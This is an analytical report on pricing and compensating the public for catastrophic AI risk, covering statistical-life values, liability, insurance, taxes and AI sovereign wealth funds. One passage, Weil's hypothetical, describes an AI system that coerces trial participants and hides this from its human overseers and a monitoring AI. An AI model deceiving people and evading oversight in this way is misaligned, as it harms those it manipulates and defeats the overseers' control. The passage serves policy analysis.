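Suppose 10,000 drivers would each pay $1,000 for a device that reduces their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the devices would save one of them. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which people or regulators trade money for small changes in the risk of death, scaled up to one death, so it doesn't mean that any driver has agreed to die for $10 million.

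*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the figure to AI. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million or more, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 a person. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year, about $85,000. But the payment would protect the rest of someone's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so Jones spreads it over the ten or twenty years in which the catastrophe might happen, which makes it roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

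Jones wants to know how much a country should spend on making AI safer, which also depends on how well the spending works. His rule of thumb is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income to spend, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. An average American consumes $56,000 a year, so *v* is about 180 if a life is valued at $10 million. With a risk of 1% and a cautious 0.01 for *η*, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Jones's full model assumes that spending reduces the risk more, and in its main example the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but in a third of them it was zero because the risk was tiny or spending hardly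 reduced it.

Compensation does not depend on *η*. If no amount of research could make AI safer, Jones would recommend spending nothing, but the claims processor would be in just as much danger and could ask for just as much money. Jones also works out what people would pay to avoid a risk, whereas compensation depends on what they would accept to bear it. The first amount is limited by a person's wealth, but the second may have no limit, because she can refuse any offer. The two amounts may be fairly close for a 1 in 10,000 risk and very far apart for a 1 in 10 risk.

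### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The most detailed recent estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and cyberattacks. Even with practical safeguards, the experts put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

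We can't use these percentages directly in a calculation about deaths. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. A cyberattack that cost banks $150 billion and killed nobody would count. Mass unemployment might too, since "inequality and unemployment" is one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. A company that used the study's figures to price the risk could therefore pay for lost jobs twice.

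The price depends heavily on how many people die. Suppose there is a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 1 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, chosen at random. Each person's chance of dying is about 1 in 39,000, and at $10 million a life the price is about $260. If the same catastrophe killed everybody, simple multiplication would give $2.15 million. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise what experts believe, not measured frequencies, and that different experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

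Estimates of the chance of extinction are closer to what the calculation needs, although they cover longer periods and are older than today's models. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, estimated 0.38%. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At $10 million a life, a 0.38% risk comes to $38,000 a person and a 10% risk comes to $1 million. Two people who agree on the value of a life could therefore disagree about the payment by a factor of 26.

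### Large risks, poor countries and extinction

The $10 million figure comes from choices about very small risks, so it becomes less reliable as the risk grows. At that rate, a person would be offered $5 million for a coin flip that kills them on tails, and many people would turn that down. Someone who is already wealthy might refuse any sum. $10,000 is a reasonable starting point for debate about a 1 in 1,000 risk, but little besides the arithmetic supports $2 million for a 1 in 5 risk.

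Another problem is that the same method puts a lower price on poorer people's lives, because they have less to spend on safety. If we keep Jones's ratio of 180 years' consumption, the life of a villager who consumes $1,000 a year would be valued at $180,000. The villager would get $1,800 for a 1% risk of death, while an American would get $100,000 for the same risk.

This is less absurd than it looks, because each of them would receive about 1.8 years' consumption, and $1,800 might change the villager's life more than $100,000 would change the American's. But the villager's death would be no smaller a loss to her or her children. Using the lower price would also mean that a company owed less for the same danger if more of the people exposed to it were poor. Paying everyone the American price for a 1% risk would cost about $830 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. A company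 could not afford that, which may be a reason for it not to impose a 1% risk, but is no reason to value the villager's life less.

Extinction is also worse than many separate deaths. A driver who pays for a safer car expects his family to go on living if he dies anyway, so the $1,000 he pays doesn't measure what he would pay to protect them, their descendants and everything they might do. Jones leaves future generations out of his main calculation. When he adds one generation the size of the present population, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. If the extra money is compensation, it isn't clear who should receive it, because the people it is for don't exist yet. And if AI took permanent control but left everyone alive, a price based on deaths would count the loss as zero.

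Despite the method's many defects, the American figure is at least good enough to show whether a payment is roughly the right size. A company that instead pays people the same $1,000 whatever the danger has also chosen a price, but without giving any reasons for it.

### A ledger for three people

The previous section showed that a payment must be at least *L* + *rV*/(1 − *r*) to break even, where *L* is lost wages, *r* is the chance of being killed and *V* is the value of the person's remaining life. Suppose *V* is $10 million and everybody gets $12,000 a year for ten years, or $120,000 in total, ignoring interest and discounting.

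The claims processor loses $1,300 a month, which comes to $156,000 over ten years. A senior colleague who lost a better job loses $20,000 a year, or $200,000 over the same period. The retired surgeon has no wages to lose. If the risk over the ten years is 1%, each of them needs $101,000 for the danger, regardless of lost wages. If it is 2%, each needs about $204,000.

| | Payment | Lost wages | After wages | After a 1% risk | After a 2% risk |
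|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior colleague | $120,000 | $200,000 | −$80,000 | −$181,000 | −$284,000 |
| Claims processor | $120,000 | $156,000 | −$36,000 | −$137,000 | −$240,000 |
| Retired surgeon | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $19,000 | −$84,000 |

The senior colleague is $80,000 short before we count any risk. The surgeon breaks even at a risk of about 1.2%, so he comes out ahead at 1% and behind at 2%. Whether a basic income compensates him for the risk therefore depends on a difference much smaller than the disagreement between forecasters.

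The ledger may put too high a value on the risk to the surgeon, who is eighty. Jones values a 40-year-old's remaining life at $10 million and takes a quarter off for a risk ten years away, because the person will by then have 30 years left instead of 40. If the surgeon has ten years left, the same reasoning values his remaining life at $2.5 million, and $120,000 would cover a risk of up to about 4.6%. Many people would object to putting a lower price on an old man's life, though the same reasoning would put a higher price on a six-year-old's.

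The price also depends on the period the risk covers. A 1% risk every year adds up to about 9.6% over ten years, which raises the price from $101,000 to more than $1 million. The ledger also leaves out anything else these people gain from AI. If AI brought the surgeon a treatment he valued at $90,000, he would be slightly better off overall even at a 2% risk.

### What a real pledge would pay each person

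Nobody has promised to pay $120,000 to everyone in danger. The closest to a firm offer is Anthropic's plan to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which still needed stockholders' approval in October. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that investors valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year. At that valuation, the pledge is worth about $50 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $6 to each of the world's 8.3 billion people.

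If a life is valued at $10 million, $6 is the price of a 1 in 1.7 million chance of death. Prior (2026), in *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT) Pledges 5% Equity To Public Benefit*, mentions a rumour that Anthropic's first public share sale would value it at $2.2 trillion, which would raise the payment to about $13. OpenAI has discussed giving up 5% of its shares but has not pledged to. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, reports that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At $1.25 trillion, 5% of OpenAI's shares would pay everyone about $7.50.

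Holding Anthropic responsible for all the danger from AI would be unfair. If the total risk were 1% and Anthropic accounted for a tenth of it, its share of the price would be $10,000 for each American, but giving away the entire company would raise only about $120 a person. The fund could do a lot of good if it concentrated on a few problems, but it can't compensate the whole world for a risk near the levels experts discuss.

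### Paying everyone before anything happens

An ordinary insurer could sell an AI company a policy against human extinction very cheaply, since it would never have to pay a claim. Under a proposal known as "apocalypse insurance," the developer would instead pay every person it endangers in advance, and the amount would depend on how recklessly it behaved. A developer that could not afford the payments would have to stop.

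The argument for paying people for the risk itself starts from a view many libertarians hold, that people should pay for the damage they do to others, as when a factory owner's lead dust poisons the child next door. If the owner risks causing more damage than he could ever repay, he keeps the profits if all goes well, but his neighbours bear the losses if it doesn't. He has therefore taken something from them even if no harm occurs. Insurance can't compensate people for a disaster that kills everyone, so the money has to reach them beforehand. Aircraft also impose a tiny risk on the people in the houses below, who on this view could charge the airlines a very small amount.

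This instrument comes closest to compensating people for the risk itself, because it pays the people in danger whether or not they lose a job. The charge would also fall as the danger fell, provided someone could judge how dangerous each developer was. Its proposer did not expect the world to adopt it. He would have preferred it to government intervention, but as a last resort he called for a worldwide, state-enforced shutdown of AI until people understood what they were doing.

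The proposal allows developers to pay partly in promised future gains, and a critic thought this loophole made it nearly worthless. Suppose a company says that if it builds superintelligence, it will keep 10% of the resulting wealth and give humanity 90%. When the payment is due, it offers 91% instead. An extra 1% of almost unlimited wealth is worth more than any premium, so the company counts as having paid. But it has only changed a number in a forecast, and everyone is in as much danger as before. The critic also thought that if promises don't count, the charge could stop a project with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of making the world wonderful.

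The proposer agreed that the scheme needed more detail and said its purpose was to establish the principle that people should not stake what belongs to others unless they can cover the loss. The proposal did set a limit on what a developer could offer people for accepting the risk. A developer doesn't own the future, so it can't buy their acceptance by offering it to them. At most, it could offer the gains that exist only because of its work. If a safer company would have built the same system two years later, the developer could offer only two years' worth of gains.

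A practical test would be to make the company borrow against its future profits. If it believes those profits are worth $500 billion, it can raise cash from lenders and pay people now. The lenders would closely examine whether the profits were likely to arrive. They would have little reason to worry about extinction, since in that case they couldn't spend the money whether they had lent it or not. Borrowing could therefore replace a vague promise with money, but the interest rate would not show how dangerous the company was.

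The same critic estimated what the industry might owe for a 0.38% chance of losing 20 years of world output. Spread over the rest of the century, the bill would be about $100 billion a year, or $12 for each person. As with the value of a statistical life, the amount depends heavily on what is counted. This estimate includes only the production lost if the world ended, not the value of people's lives.

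Other critics doubted that officials could set the charge fairly, since the harm has not happened and nobody knows its probability. A government could use the same power to charge people for almost anything it disliked. A scheme would also need a standard price to stop one holdout from blocking everything, so some people would get less than they would have agreed to accept.

### Damages after a near miss

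In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes using the courts. After a large enough catastrophe, a judgment would bankrupt the company, or there might be no courts left to enforce it. So when a company's system causes a smaller harm, he would make the company pay for the catastrophe that could have happened.

In his example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A court finds that using this system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top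 of the $100,000.

The company pays for a risk its system posed to everyone, but only the people who were in the trial receive the money. Weil accepts this because his purpose is to make developers careful. A legislature that wanted to compensate the public could distribute the $2 billion to everyone, but that would be 24 cents for each person in the world, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

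A company also pays the charge only if there is a near miss. If one dangerous system in ten causes a small disaster first, an award of $2 billion makes developers expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, and fewer companies could pay that. Weil accepts that liability works badly if near misses are unlikely. A company might also reduce what it pays by preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

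American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the ordinary damages. The punitive award in the example is 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He also wants legislatures to require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that could do more harm. Developers would then start paying when they release a model, and an insurer who thought the model too dangerous could in effect keep it off the market by refusing to cover it.

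Weil admits that estimating the 0.2% would be very hard, but he points out that regulators need a similar estimate to decide how strict to be, and they have to make it before anything has gone wrong. A jury would at least know how one system had failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it is less help to someone who doubts that anybody can tell a 0.2% risk from a 2% one, since confusing the two would make the award ten times too large or too small.

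### Fees for a government guarantee

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks a company that feared these damages might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He proposes a compulsory programme for models above a certain amount of computing power. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the losses if a disaster later occurred.

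A survey of experts, including people at the companies, would set the fees. Developers have a reason to play down the risk, so Trout suggests a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the risk at 5% when the group had predicted that only 15% would, everyone who gave that answer scores well. An expert who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. The government could also exclude a company's own estimate when calculating that company's fee.

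Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers, because research useful to everyone should attract money from many companies. In the standard version, the government adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project, squares the total, and tops up the project's funding to that amount. If four developers each give $1 million, the project ends up with $16 million, including $12 million from the government. A project that gets $4 million from one developer receives nothing extra.

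The US government based a similar fee for nuclear power plants on each plant's maximum output, so an operator could pay less by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully. Trout's fees could have the same flaw if they depended only on computing power. Two companies that trained equally large models would pay the same, even if one had skipped its safety tests. The fee would fall with the risk only if it reflected experts' assessments of each company's model.

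The programme works well as compensation for disasters that leave a working government. If a model helped someone release a virus that killed 100,000 people, the victims' families could claim from a state with far more money than the developer. But Trout notes that governments can't pay after human extinction either. The fees would lead to safer models, which most people would prefer to a small cheque, but nobody would receive money for having been in danger.

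People in other countries might not be compensated even after a smaller disaster. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that national liability systems can't deal with harms that cross many borders, because courts, insurance markets and standards of compensation differ so much. She looks at vaccine injury programmes and nuclear liability treaties, which use pooled funds and don't always require victims to prove fault. A similar fund for AI could pay a family in Azerbaijan for an American company's mistake. Tran doubts that countries racing each other to build AI would agree on one. She also asks why taxpayers should guarantee a private technology that, unlike vaccines, may not clearly serve the public.

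### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

Insurers use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes that would be too expensive for them to cover alone. Investors put money into a locked account and earn interest. If a disaster meets conditions set in advance, such as a certain wind speed, the money goes to cover the losses. Otherwise the investors get it back.

An AI developer could issue a bond of this kind. Suppose investors put in $1 billion and think there is a 2% chance each year that they will lose it all. They will want at least $20 million a year in extra interest. If the company's safety work lowers their estimate to 1%, the extra interest could fall to $10 million. The developer pays for the risk each year, and pays less as the risk falls. Victims don't have to wait for a lawsuit, and the account could pay 10,000 of them $100,000 each.

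One proposal would let each developer choose which events trigger its bond, and investors would demand higher interest if the conditions were vague or too narrow. It is designed for the failures of present-day AI systems and deliberately leaves out extinction. That is sensible, because investors have no reason to charge more interest for a catastrophe that would kill them. They might prefer a bond that covered only chatbot errors, and a company with a very dangerous model could then pay very little interest. Someone who lived through the danger unharmed would get nothing from the account.

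### Matching each tax to its harm

The instruments described so far all require someone to estimate a risk. Taxes are easier to collect if they fall on things that officials can measure, such as profits, electricity or computing power. Faivre and Cen argue that the choice of what to tax should depend on the harm and on the purpose of the tax. A tax meant to discourage a harmful activity should fall as close to that activity as possible, but one meant to share the gains from AI can fall on profits, since it doesn't have to change anyone's conduct.

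They describe several taxes that could be used to respond to job losses. One is a tax on the use of AI services, which could replace the payroll tax that companies stop paying when they automate, and make them think harder before automating. It could be charged per token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes.

This tax would be a very bad measure of danger. Suppose the charge is $1 per million tokens. A chatbot that answers calls for electricity companies and processes a trillion tokens a year would cost its users $1 million a year in tax. A model that helps someone design a virus might need only a million tokens, which would be taxed at $1.

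Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk as a cost to society even if no catastrophe happens, because people fear it and pay for precautions. For the largest models, they consider taxes on unusually high profits, which would reach the companies that gain most. But they recognise that such taxes do not "price particular externalities at the margin", meaning that a company would not pay more if it took an extra risk. The Windfall Clause has the same weakness.

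When harm is hard to reverse, they recommend charging early for the activity that causes it. For AI, that could mean a tax on training a very large model or releasing one without safeguards. The government could lower the rate for models that did well on safety tests, so that the tax fell with the risk. Companies would then have a reason to train models to pass the tests, and to keep them just below any size at which the tax began. Weil doubts that any tax could be accurate enough. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, but we can't yet measure how much one company's decision adds to the danger from AI.

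Some harms may be wrong to tax at all. Faivre and Cen give the examples of discrimination and lost privacy, where a price could suggest that some wrongdoing is acceptable. They don't include catastrophe, but the objection is surely as strong when a company risks somebody's life. They also warn that companies may treat a tax on unsafe AI development as the price of a licence. A government could still ban the most dangerous systems and tax the remaining risk from the ones it allows.

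| Instrument | Who pays? | Who gets the money? | When? | Does the charge fall as the risk falls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalypse insurance | The developer | Everyone in danger | Before any harm | Yes, if someone can judge each developer |
| Punitive damages | The developer or its insurer | People hurt in a near miss | After the near miss | Yes, if near misses are likely enough |
| Indemnity fee | The developer | The government, for safety research | At each training run | Only if the fee reflects each model's safety |
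| Catastrophe bond | The developer, then investors | Victims of a listed event | After the event | Yes, for disasters that investors would survive |
| Tax on AI use | Companies that use AI | The government | With each use | No |
| Tax on very high profits | The most profitable companies | The government | After the profits | No |
| Tax on risky training or release | The developer | The government | At training or release | Partly, if safer models pay less |

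Only apocalypse insurance pays everyone in danger. A government could combine the other schemes with a payment to the public, for example by charging developers a fee for each training run and dividing part of it among its citizens. It would then have to choose between paying people for the danger and spending the money on reducing it. Safety research is the better use as long as it still works well, so the amount people received might be a poor measure of how much the scheme benefited them.

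### What would make a transfer count towards the risk

If an AI company already pays people for lost work and wants part of next month's payment to count as compensation for catastrophic risk, it has to say so when it pays. That part also has to be in addition to what the company had already promised for lost jobs.

The money also has to reach the people in danger, including children, retired people and people in countries where the company has no customers, and it has to reach them while they can still use it. If the company offers a share of future gains instead of cash, recipients should be able to enforce the promise and sell it today, and the company should count only gains that people would not otherwise have had.

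The payment has to depend on the risk of catastrophe. If independent experts raise their estimate from 1% to 2%, the payment should roughly double, and if better safeguards halve the risk, the payment can halve. A payment that depends only on the company's profits is profit-sharing, even if the company calls it a risk payment. Only the money left over after replacing lost wages can count as payment for the risk. A person who takes it must also keep her right to object, to sue and to vote for a ban, unless she has separately agreed to give up those rights for a price she was free to refuse.

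At the American value of life, a 1% risk over ten years costs about $840 a month. The company would have to pay the retired surgeon that much and the claims processor about $2,140, of which $1,300 would replace her wages. Paying each of them $1,000 would cover the surgeon's risk but leave the claims processor $300 short of her old wages, with nothing for the risk.

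## Whether payments for lost jobs weaken pressure to reduce the risk

Suppose the claims processor has been getting her $1,000 a month for a year when Congress considers a law that would make AI companies test new models for six months before releasing them. The company that finances her fund says the delay would force it to cut the payments. She now has a reason to hope the law fails, even though nobody has told her the money is compensation for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

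Payments for lost jobs could weaken the pressure for safety in this way even if no developer claims that the payments compensate people for the risk. They could also weaken it by making the government depend on income from AI, or by taking up time that politicians would otherwise spend on safety.

### The public as a shareholder

President Trump has said he wants the public to share in AI companies' success. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that this would make people "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Five days later he said he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, which would become "very rich". He added, according to Huamani, "I think it'll make it very popular." If "it" meant AI, he was hoping the payments would make AI popular, which is what their critics fear. Fortune (2026) reported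 later that month that the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with one.

AI companies could benefit from the popularity of these payments. Rao (2026) notes in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that Anthropic made its pledge before a very large share sale and amid "increasingly negative public reactions" to AI. Supporters of the Windfall Clause had already suggested that signing it could lower a company's political risk. This doesn't show that the companies are insincere, since a payment can be both generous and good for business.

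Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public far more than 5%. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. That is $350 billion a year for about 340 million people. The claims processor would get about $86 a month towards the $1,300 she has lost. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it.

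How much a stake in AI companies changes what voters want depends on its size. Suppose the companies can make an extra $10 billion by skipping a safety test, and skipping it adds a 1 in 1 million chance that AI kills everyone. If a life is valued at $10 million, that added risk is equivalent to a loss of $10 per person. If Americans own no shares, they gain nothing from skipping the test, so they should want it. If they collectively own 5% of the companies, each gains about $1.50 and should still want the test. But if they own half, each gains nearly $15, and a voter who considers only her own money and safety is better off without the test.

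She isn't necessarily making a mistake. People who gain from a risk have a reason to accept more of it, and a payment that made up for a danger would probably reduce opposition to it. But the $15 goes only to Americans, while the risk reaches all 8.3 billion people. At the same price per life, the risk to all of them costs $83 billion, more than eight times what the companies gain. Voters may also notice a dividend in their bank accounts more than a 1 in 1 million chance of death.

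A defender of public ownership can reply that today's shareholders have even more reason to skip the test. Someone who owns 1% of the companies would gain $100 million from skipping it and face the same $10 risk as everyone else. The public would probably be more careful if it had a say in the decision.

### Shares that carry votes

Sanders wants the public to have that say. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he mentions the fear that AI could one day "function independently, with potentially catastrophic consequences", and argues that the government should use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. He also says Americans must be able to "slow it down". Under the bill, a seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

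His bill therefore responds to both subjects of this report, using dividends to share the gains and votes to control the danger. Some supporters care more about the votes. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) quotes the policy researcher Todd Tucker, who says the bigger reason to consider the idea is "greater democratic control". A 5% stake would provide much less control, because the other shareholders could easily outvote the government.

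The commission would have a conflict of interest, because its votes would affect the value of its own fund. If slowing AI down cut the value of the shares by 10%, the dividend would fall by about $100 a person, and every household would notice. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) expect the fund's managers to support chip sales "with the same zeal as the company's private investors". They say public pension funds already have this problem, because their managers' duty to earn money overwhelms any wish to use their shares in the public interest.

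An essay from the think tank CEPR objects that a fund would give more power to people loyal to Trump. Congress's list would limit a president's choice of commissioners, but the people on it might not be willing to oppose him. Even a commission that did its job perfectly would answer to Americans, so people in other countries would face the risk without getting a dividend or a vote.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would use separate policies to share the wealth from AI and to influence how companies behave. For the first, they favour a tax on AI, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use. For the second, they want governments to build public AI models that private ones would have to match, and they point to Apertus, a language model developed by Swiss public institutions. However, an energy tax raises more money when data centres use more energy, so it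 has a milder version of the same problem. And a good public model might pressure companies to be open about their data but not to delay a dangerous model.

A government can also separate money from control by holding a "golden share", which gives it vetoes but no dividends. The US government has one in U.S. Steel. A golden share in an AI company could let officials block a risky training run without reducing anyone's income from that share.

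### A government that needs the money

In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) warns that a fund "may simply protect AI companies against regulation and competition". He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be offering shares as a kind of insurance against regulation. Nathan Sanders and Schneier similarly think AI billionaires are open to giving up shares because they expect more than a dollar's worth of favourable policies for every dollar they give.

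The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the 5% stake "transparently a way to align everyone with AI vendor profits". It points out that the government came to support the chipmaker Intel after taking 10% of the company. It also objects that the plan would make people who lost their jobs depend on the success of the companies that replaced them.

The size of the stake also affects how much the payments might weaken pressure to reduce the risk. At July's valuation, a fund that held 5% of OpenAI and paid out 4% of the stake's value each year would provide $1.7 billion. That is unlikely to change the federal government's policy on AI, since the government collects about $5 trillion a year, roughly 3,000 times as much. The government also taxes companies' profits at 21%, which gives it a larger interest in OpenAI's future profits than a 5% stake would. The senator's fund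 could have more effect on policy, because its $350 billion a year would equal about 7% of federal revenue and few politicians would want to explain why the dividend had fallen.

The oil industry provides some evidence that governments protect the industries that pay them. Nathan Sanders and Schneier argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on climate change. But Norway has also found a way to reduce the conflict. As Zuckerman explains, its fund invests the oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world, so the country depends less on oil. An AI fund could likewise sell its AI shares and buy others, though it would then lose its votes at the AI companies.

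The blog post that attacks the 5% stake also responds to this worry. It notes that Britain collects significant taxes on fossil fuels but has still promoted electric cars, and that governments tax cigarettes while tightly controlling them.

Tobacco is a less reassuring case, because states had a financial reason to keep the companies they regulated out of bankruptcy. In 1998, the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states billions of dollars a year to settle claims for the cost of treating smokers. Five years later, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and attorneys general from many of them asked for a smaller bond. States still kept raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking in restaurants.

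A government that depended on AI might behave the same way. It could accept tests, audits and incident reports, which companies can usually afford, but resist a long ban on training or a court award large enough to ruin a developer. This may not matter much if the risk of catastrophe is small, but if the risk is as large as some experts think, people could need the measures the government would resist.

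### Time spent on sharing the gains

Critics of OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper accused the company of offering grand ideas instead of rules. Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Leicht argued that changes this large need years of political work and won't happen just because a company suggests them. He didn't object to sharing the gains, but he wanted the industry to put its lobbying and political money behind such policies.

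Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the paper's ideas on audits and incident reporting were good. He contrasted them with the work of Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future had campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law and later proposed an "AI dividend".

Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, compares OpenAI's paper with SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols, much like those OpenAI now recommends. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a state making the rules. He also says that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team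 working on controlling superhuman AI but gave it only 1% or 2%. Both episodes are good reasons to judge a company by its actions, but they happened before the 2026 paper, so OpenAI's latest plans for sharing wealth can't have caused them.

Salvaggio accuses OpenAI of shifting attention from its present systems to "imaginary problems" that would arise only with a far more powerful technology. This is almost the opposite of the worry that talk about money distracts people from catastrophe. Someone who shares his view might also count discussion of human extinction as a distraction.

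The companies can reply that they asked for safety rules in the same documents that proposed the payments. Anthropic pledged its shares in October 2026, and in November its chief executive called for governments to have the power to block risky training, which suggests that the pledge was not meant to replace regulation. Bores and Senator Sanders have also each proposed both sharing the gains and controlling the danger. Politicians who care about AI may care about both. But they might find it easier to pass a popular dividend than a law that delays a popular product, and then feel that they have dealt with AI.

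### When residents are offered money for a danger

The best-known evidence on paying people to accept a danger suggests that money can increase opposition. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, reports 1993 interviews with 305 people in a part of central Switzerland that might have had to host a nuclear waste store. About 51% said they would accept the store in their community. When the interviewers asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident between roughly $2,200 and $6,500 a year, only 25% said yes. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, just one person changed their mind.

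Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. Many residents had been willing to do their share for the country, but the offer made the store a business deal they didn't like.

The design allows other explanations. Everyone heard the question without money first, and no comparison group answered twice without an offer, so people may have reconsidered partly because the interviewer asked again. The payments were also hypothetical, and a person who turned down $6,500 in an interview might accept a real payment. Other researchers have suggested that people see such offers as bribes, or as a sign that the site is more dangerous than they had thought.

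In *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018) avoided the problem of asking people twice by dividing 6,568 German households at random into three groups for a hypothetical vote on new power lines. Support was 66.8% in the group with no offer and 62.6% among households offered €100, €250 or €500 a year for themselves. This fall of about four points was much smaller than the Swiss one, and it disappeared when the researchers left out people in cities. Offering the money to the community instead made no clear difference. Among those who voted against the lines, 37% said they took the compensation as a bad sign, and 10% said it was too low.

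However, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2024) found in *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, a randomised choice experiment, that combining a local vote with payments could help communities accept nuclear waste. So we can't assume that offering money will always make people more hostile or always make them less so.

If the Swiss and German results do apply to AI, a company that openly paid people for the danger might increase the pressure for safety. By the previous section's figures, $840 a month is the price of a 1% risk of death over ten years, so anyone who received that sum for the danger could work out roughly how dangerous the company thought AI was. They couldn't work this out from a payment for lost jobs. A company that wanted to keep people calm would therefore have a good reason to talk only about jobs, but a company might also do so because it was thinking only about jobs.

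I doubt the effect would be as large for AI as it was in Switzerland. Half the Swiss residents were willing to accept the waste without payment, and few people seem to think they have a civic duty to put up with a risk of extinction. The Swiss were also asked whether they would accept the waste, while nobody asks people who receive money from AI companies whether they accept the risk.

### What polls show, and what nobody has measured

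Americans worry about both lost jobs and catastrophe. The share of U.S. workers who fear that technology could make their own jobs obsolete rose from 20% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). Worry about jobs in general is more common, with more than half of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll fearing that AI would cause job losses (The American Bazaar, *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows*, 2026).

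Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control.

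Far more people want safety standards (73%) than fear for their own jobs (27%), so payments for lost work probably wouldn't remove most of the support for those standards. These figures don't show that people care more about extinction than about their jobs, because one question was about a threat to everyone and the other was about the respondent's own work.

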